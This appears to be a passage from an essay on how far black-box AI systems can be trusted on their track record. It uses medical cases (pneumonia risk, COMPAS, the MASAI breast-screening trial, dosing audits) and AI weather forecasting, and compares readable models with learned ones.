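In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that building researchers' own knowledge into a system is satisfying and helps at first, but that progress then levels off and a system that relies on large amounts of computation overtakes it. In his examples of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, methods based on search or learning beat methods based on human understanding of the problem.

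In all four examples, researchers could easily get the right answer. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, and every game has a known result, but researchers can't try a million doses on a patient. Sutton's argument is also about how to build a system that performs well. It doesn't settle how people should check one, so a formula may still be a good way to test a dosing model even if it is a poor way to build one.

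Defenders of black boxes in medicine add that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilizes mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. On this view, doctors should care more about whether a treatment has been carefully tested than whether anyone can explain it.

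This is a strong argument against requiring an explanation for everything, but lithium supports it less well than it seems to. Doctors don't know why lithium works, but they know a good deal about when it becomes dangerous. The kidneys remove it from the body, and the gap between a useful and a poisonous dose is small, so doctors measure its level in the blood, check kidney function, and follow explicit rules about which other drugs to avoid. Lithium also doesn't change, while a company may update its AI model several times a year.

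Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the philosophical version of the argument, which they call computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They imagine "dose-AI", a black box that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if dose-AI is reliable, even if nobody can follow its calculations. Four kinds of evidence can show that it is reliable:

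- developers have compared its results with known solutions and experimental data;
- its results don't depend on some accidental feature of the model;
- similar systems have a history of success or failure;
- experts have judged and approved it.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that using a second program to explain a black box only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the second program is right. This is a good objection to explanations added afterwards, but it has less force against a model that people can read directly, which needs no second program to explain it.

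Their position on transparency isn't entirely consistent. They present reliabilism as an approach that doesn't require transparency, but later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. If transparency is necessary, a good track record alone cannot be enough to establish reliability.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that a reliable system needs more than a good record. It must tend to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, including new ones. Durán's example is a 2016 program by Wu and Zhang that sorted about 1,850 ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. Its AUC was 0.954, meaning it had about a 95% chance of scoring a random criminal's photo higher than a random non-criminal's. Durán treats this as about 95% accuracy, which is a different measure. When Wu and Zhang retrained the program on random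 labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original program had found a real pattern in the photos.

Durán still considers the program unreliable, because facial features alone can't justify believing that someone is a criminal. Other critics noticed that the non-criminals in the published examples wore white collars and seemed to smile slightly. If the program relied on such differences, testing it on more photos from the same sources would only have confirmed its high score.

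### Why a model rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks, which are black boxes, were the most accurate. A less accurate model learned readable rules, including the surprising rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

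Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* why pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients. But the hospital would use the model to decide who needed treatment, and it might have sent asthma patients home because treatment had saved earlier ones.

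Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it, while 11% of other patients die. A model that predicts 5% for asthma patients will be right about past patients, including those in the test data, because they also received intensive care. The error would appear only after the hospital followed the model, stopped giving these patients intensive care, and 20% of them died. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* uses the same case to warn that high accuracy on test data wasn't enough.

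The researchers could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but they rejected it because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, it might have also rated pregnant women as low risk because they received extra care. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, a simpler model that adds up weighted scores for the patient's features. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

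Someone could have found the problem in the neural network by entering the same patient with and without asthma, but only if they had thought to test asthma. They would then have had to think of pregnancy, and so on through all the other features and their combinations. Users of a readable model can look at the model to see what to ask about.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to 14,199 of these patients with a type of model that is both readable and accurate. Its prediction has the form

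*g*(risk) = β₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

Each *fⱼ* is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the score, and each *fᵢⱼ* shows the combined effect of a pair of features. β₀ is a constant, and *g* converts a probability into a score that can be written as a sum. Doctors can look at every curve and redraw any that are wrong. On this task, the readable model did slightly better than random forests, a common black-box method, with an AUC of 0.858 compared with 0.846. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843.

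The curves showed the asthma effect again, and similar effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They also showed that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because the records listed every rate considered normal as 0. But doctors questioned the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, and a false pattern that looks medically sensible could easily pass the same inspection.

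Whether the asthma rule is an error depends on the model's purpose. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) treats the original model as correct for actuarial use, because an insurer wants to know how many patients will die under normal care. The model needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. A test result therefore supports using a system only for the decision that the test represents.

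### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees with Durán and Jongsma that added explanations are a poor basis for trust, but concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read from the start instead of black boxes. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. One that matches it 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

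Rudin rejects as a myth the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, at least for data organized into meaningful features such as age or blood pressure. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of method did.

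Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. According to Rudin, a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information. If people enter each of 130 items wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and a judge could see this omission at once if the model were readable.

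Rudin's argument is most convincing when a model's inputs are a short list of features. Much professional work starts instead with scans, conversations and hundreds of pages of notes, and nobody has written a short set of rules that can interpret a medical record. Rudin acknowledges that learned models have a large advantage with images and that readability is harder to define there. But many of the final steps in this work involve only a few numbers. For example, a language model may be the best way to find a patient's latest creatinine result in the notes, while the dose calculation that follows doesn't need a black box.

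### Weather forecasting without the equations

In weather forecasting, learned models have overtaken explicit rules based on well-understood science. Since the 1950s, forecasters have divided the atmosphere into a grid of cells and used equations for the conservation of momentum, mass, energy and moisture. A computer calculates how wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each cell will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until the forecast extends to next week. Clouds and turbulence are often smaller than a cell, so specialists write simplified formulas for them.

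The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the best physical weather models. In February 2025, it put a learned model called AIFS into operation alongside the physical one. AIFS predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current state and the one six hours earlier. It learned to do this from decades of past weather and doesn't solve the physical model's equations. For a ten-day forecast, it makes 40 of these six-hour predictions in a row, using each one as input for the next.

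| Learned model | Compared with | Result its developers reported |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast (Google DeepMind, 2023) | ECMWF's main physical forecast | More accurate on 90% of 1,380 measures |
| GenCast (Google DeepMind, 2024) | ECMWF's set of alternative physical forecasts | More accurate on 97.2% of 1,320 measures |
| AIFS, single forecast (ECMWF, February 2025) | ECMWF's physical model | Up to 20% better, including on the tracks of tropical cyclones |
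| AIFS, set of forecasts (ECMWF, July 2025) | ECMWF's set of physical forecasts | Up to 20% better, including on surface temperature |

The measures in the first two rows overlap because each combination of variable, height and forecast day counts as a separate measure. The 20% gain is the largest, and the typical gain is smaller. The learned models still have a broad advantage, and they need a tiny fraction of the computing time and energy.

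AI weather models have done worse on extremes. Many early models learned by minimizing the average squared error, which rewards cautious forecasts. If a storm may hit either of two towns, such a model tends to predict a weaker storm over both. Newer models that produce a set of possible forecasts largely avoid this, but they still have few examples of the rarest events to learn from. If a heatwave occurs on average once a century at a given place, there is a 67% chance that 40 years of records contain no example of it (0.99⁴⁰).

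In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that ECMWF's physical model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind more accurately than several learned models, including GraphCast. The learned models tended to underestimate the records. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained a learned model on data without strong tropical cyclones, and it failed to forecast the strongest ones. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean region, the model could still forecast them there, so it had learned from strong cyclones in other regions. But in preliminary comparisons from the 2025 Atlantic season, a Google DeepMind model designed for cyclones gave the best track forecasts.

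The learned models still depend on physical models. No instrument measures the whole atmosphere, so ECMWF estimates its current state by combining millions of observations with a short forecast from its physical model. AIFS starts from that estimate and was trained on estimates made the same way for past decades. Some newer systems forecast directly from observations, but the best-known of them, Aardvark, also learned from data produced with the help of a physical model.

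Weather forecasting is unusually well suited to judging a black box by its results. Forecasters learn within days whether a forecast was right, and they can test a new model on years of past weather. A forecast also doesn't change the weather, whereas in the pneumonia data, doctors had acted on the patients' risk before anyone recorded the outcome, which hid that risk.

### A medical trial that measured outcomes

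Medicine can produce similar evidence, but slowly. In the Swedish MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had breast cancer screening either with or without AI. In the usual procedure, two radiologists examined each mammogram. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores.

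Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. The higher detection rate alone doesn't show that women benefited, because some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Jessie Gommers, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

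This is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial shows that screening with AI was not much worse, and possibly better, while requiring much less work. It doesn't show whether fewer women died. Radiologists still read every mammogram, so the results are little evidence of how well the program works alone.

None of this required anyone to know why the program gave a particular mammogram a score of 3. A screening service can defend using the program by citing the outcomes of 53,000 women who were screened with it.

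### What 1,000 cases without an error prove

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each case and that the cases are independent. The chance of *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. This "rule of three" gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

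| Cases without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

At an error rate of 0.3%, a hospital that orders 50,000 doses a year would get 150 of them wrong. If auditors find one failure in 1,000 cases, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 0.47%. Whether these rates are acceptable depends on the alternative. If pharmacists working without the system get 1% of the same doses wrong, refusing to use it would harm more patients.

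The limit applies to the average over all cases, and the failure rate in a rare group can be much higher. Suppose a dosing model always omits the 0.85, and one patient in 1,000 is a woman whose dose depends on it. An audit of 1,000 doses has a 37% chance of including no such woman and so missing the error. The 0.3% limit is still correct, since the true failure rate is 0.1%, but the model fails all of these women. An audit can support a claim about a group only if it includes enough members of that group. If it finds no errors in 20 cases from a group, the group's failure rate could still be 14%, and with only two cases it could be 78%.

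Conditions also change. If the hospital opens a ward for elderly patients where 5% are women like this, the failure rate there will be 5%, almost 17 times the limit from the audit, even though the model hasn't changed. If the model is updated, the count of clean cases strictly speaking starts again from zero, unless someone can show that the update doesn't affect these doses.

The cases may not be independent either. If the 1,000 doses went to 50 patients, 20 each, and the model is always right or always wrong for a given patient, the audit contains 50 independent cases and the limit is about 6%.

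This assumes that auditors recognize a failure when they see one. Park and colleagues' participants reported an error in reasoning with a missing step only roughly 40% of the time. If auditors catch errors at that rate, the limit rises from 0.3% to about 0.75%. Where experts disagree about the right answer, as the four nephrologists did, auditors can't agree on which answers to count as failures.

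Outcomes can settle some disagreements, but measuring them takes time. The last women joined the MASAI trial in December 2022, and the interval cancer results appeared more than three years later. Detecting small effects also requires many patients. In a 2025 study of almost 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, Penda Health and OpenAI tested a language model that warned clinicians about possible mistakes. Among the patients they later surveyed, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the model were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, a trial would need about 24,000 patients in each group to answer the survey.

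### Using rules around a learned system

Most hospitals can combine explicit rules with a learned black box. They can use the rules to limit what the system does, test it before use, or grade its answers.

Rules can limit a model during training or afterwards. Rudin mentions models whose output developers force to increase as one of the inputs increases, and Caruana used a restriction of this kind to repair an implausible change in risk above the age of 100. A hospital can also apply a rule to the model's output. A language model could read the woman's notes and propose a dose, while an ordinary program applies the full formula and blocks any dose that contradicts the label. This protects the woman even if nobody understands the model, as long as the model copied the right creatinine from her notes.

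Using rules as tests can fill some of the gaps in a clean record. The hospital can generate 10,000 imaginary women with a clearance near the threshold instead of waiting for 20 real ones, calculate the right dose for each with the formula, and compare the model's answers. A model that omits the 0.85 would fail. If a model made no mistakes and the imaginary patients were a fair sample of such women, its failure rate for them would be at most about 0.03%. The hospital still needs real cases, because real records contain old results, misprints and missing weights that generated patients can't reveal. The formula also can't test decisions it doesn't cover, such as whether a patient should have the drug at all.

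Where no formula exists, experts can write criteria for individual cases. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, had 20 senior physicians write 240 rules for 40 difficult cases, six for each. A rule could describe an acceptable treatment, the conditions under which it was acceptable, or what to do if it became impossible. The AI system, MCE, never saw these rules while it worked. The researchers used them to grade 2,250 treatment plans from 250 physicians, on a scale from 0 to 100:

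| Support the physicians had | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4 |
| A search tool with the same medical sources as MCE | 61.1 |
| MCE | 66.3 |

This design avoids XCON's maintenance problem because the experts needed rules for only 40 cases, not all of lung cancer. It also allows several acceptable plans, which a single answer key would not. But the score measures how fully a plan covers the experts' requirements, so a bad plan can score well by mentioning every requirement, and a good plan that the experts didn't think of may lose points. The scores correlated fairly well (0.67) with physicians' judgments of whether whole plans were acceptable. No patients received treatment based on these plans, and several of the researchers work for the company that makes MCE.

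MCE's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians who used it. Either the physicians left out useful advice, or they left out material that earned points but that they considered unimportant. Without patient outcomes, the study can't show which is true.

Weather researchers have also combined the two approaches in one model. NeuralGCM, which Google researchers and colleagues published in 2024, calculates large-scale air movements with physical equations that scientists trust. It uses a neural network for clouds and other small-scale processes, replacing simplified formulas that were always partly guesswork.

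### What a professional can answer for

A pharmacist who has only a black box's record can say that the system was right in 1,000 audited cases, that the hospital uses the tested version, and that the data entered for the 80-year-old woman are correct, but not why the standard dose is right for her. The pharmacist will find it hardest to establish whether those 1,000 cases are relevant to her. The system's failure rate may be different for women, for patients over 75, and for patients whose clearance is close to the threshold, and the audit may include nobody who, like her, belongs to all three groups.

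Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable result doesn't by itself justify acting on it. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both can trust the algorithm and give safety as their reason. The algorithm's track record doesn't show which choice is right, so doctors have to justify the choice themselves, together with the baby's parents.

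Durán and Jongsma also argue that doctors can be responsible for using machines they can't fully explain, such as MRI scanners. That is true, but engineers understand how a scanner produces its images and can often trace a fault. There may be nobody who can do the same for a large neural network. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

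If a person makes the final decision, the relevant record is that of the person and the AI working together. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends reliabilism to teams of people and AI, and treats complementary performance, in which the team is more accurate than either member alone, as one sign that its results are reliable. The doctors who answered dermatology questions with CORA did not achieve complementary performance, because they were less accurate than CORA alone. A hospital that quoted CORA's score would therefore overstate how often its doctors' decisions were right.

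Professions also differ in whether they accept a tool's track record as a reason to rely on it. A radiologist in a screening programme can cite a trial, and US law lets a maker offer evidence of performance for software whose basis clinicians can't review. A lawyer must verify citations however good the research tool's record is. Looking up a case is quick, as is checking the woman's dose against the formula, so a pharmacist who skipped the calculation because of the tool's record would struggle to defend that decision.
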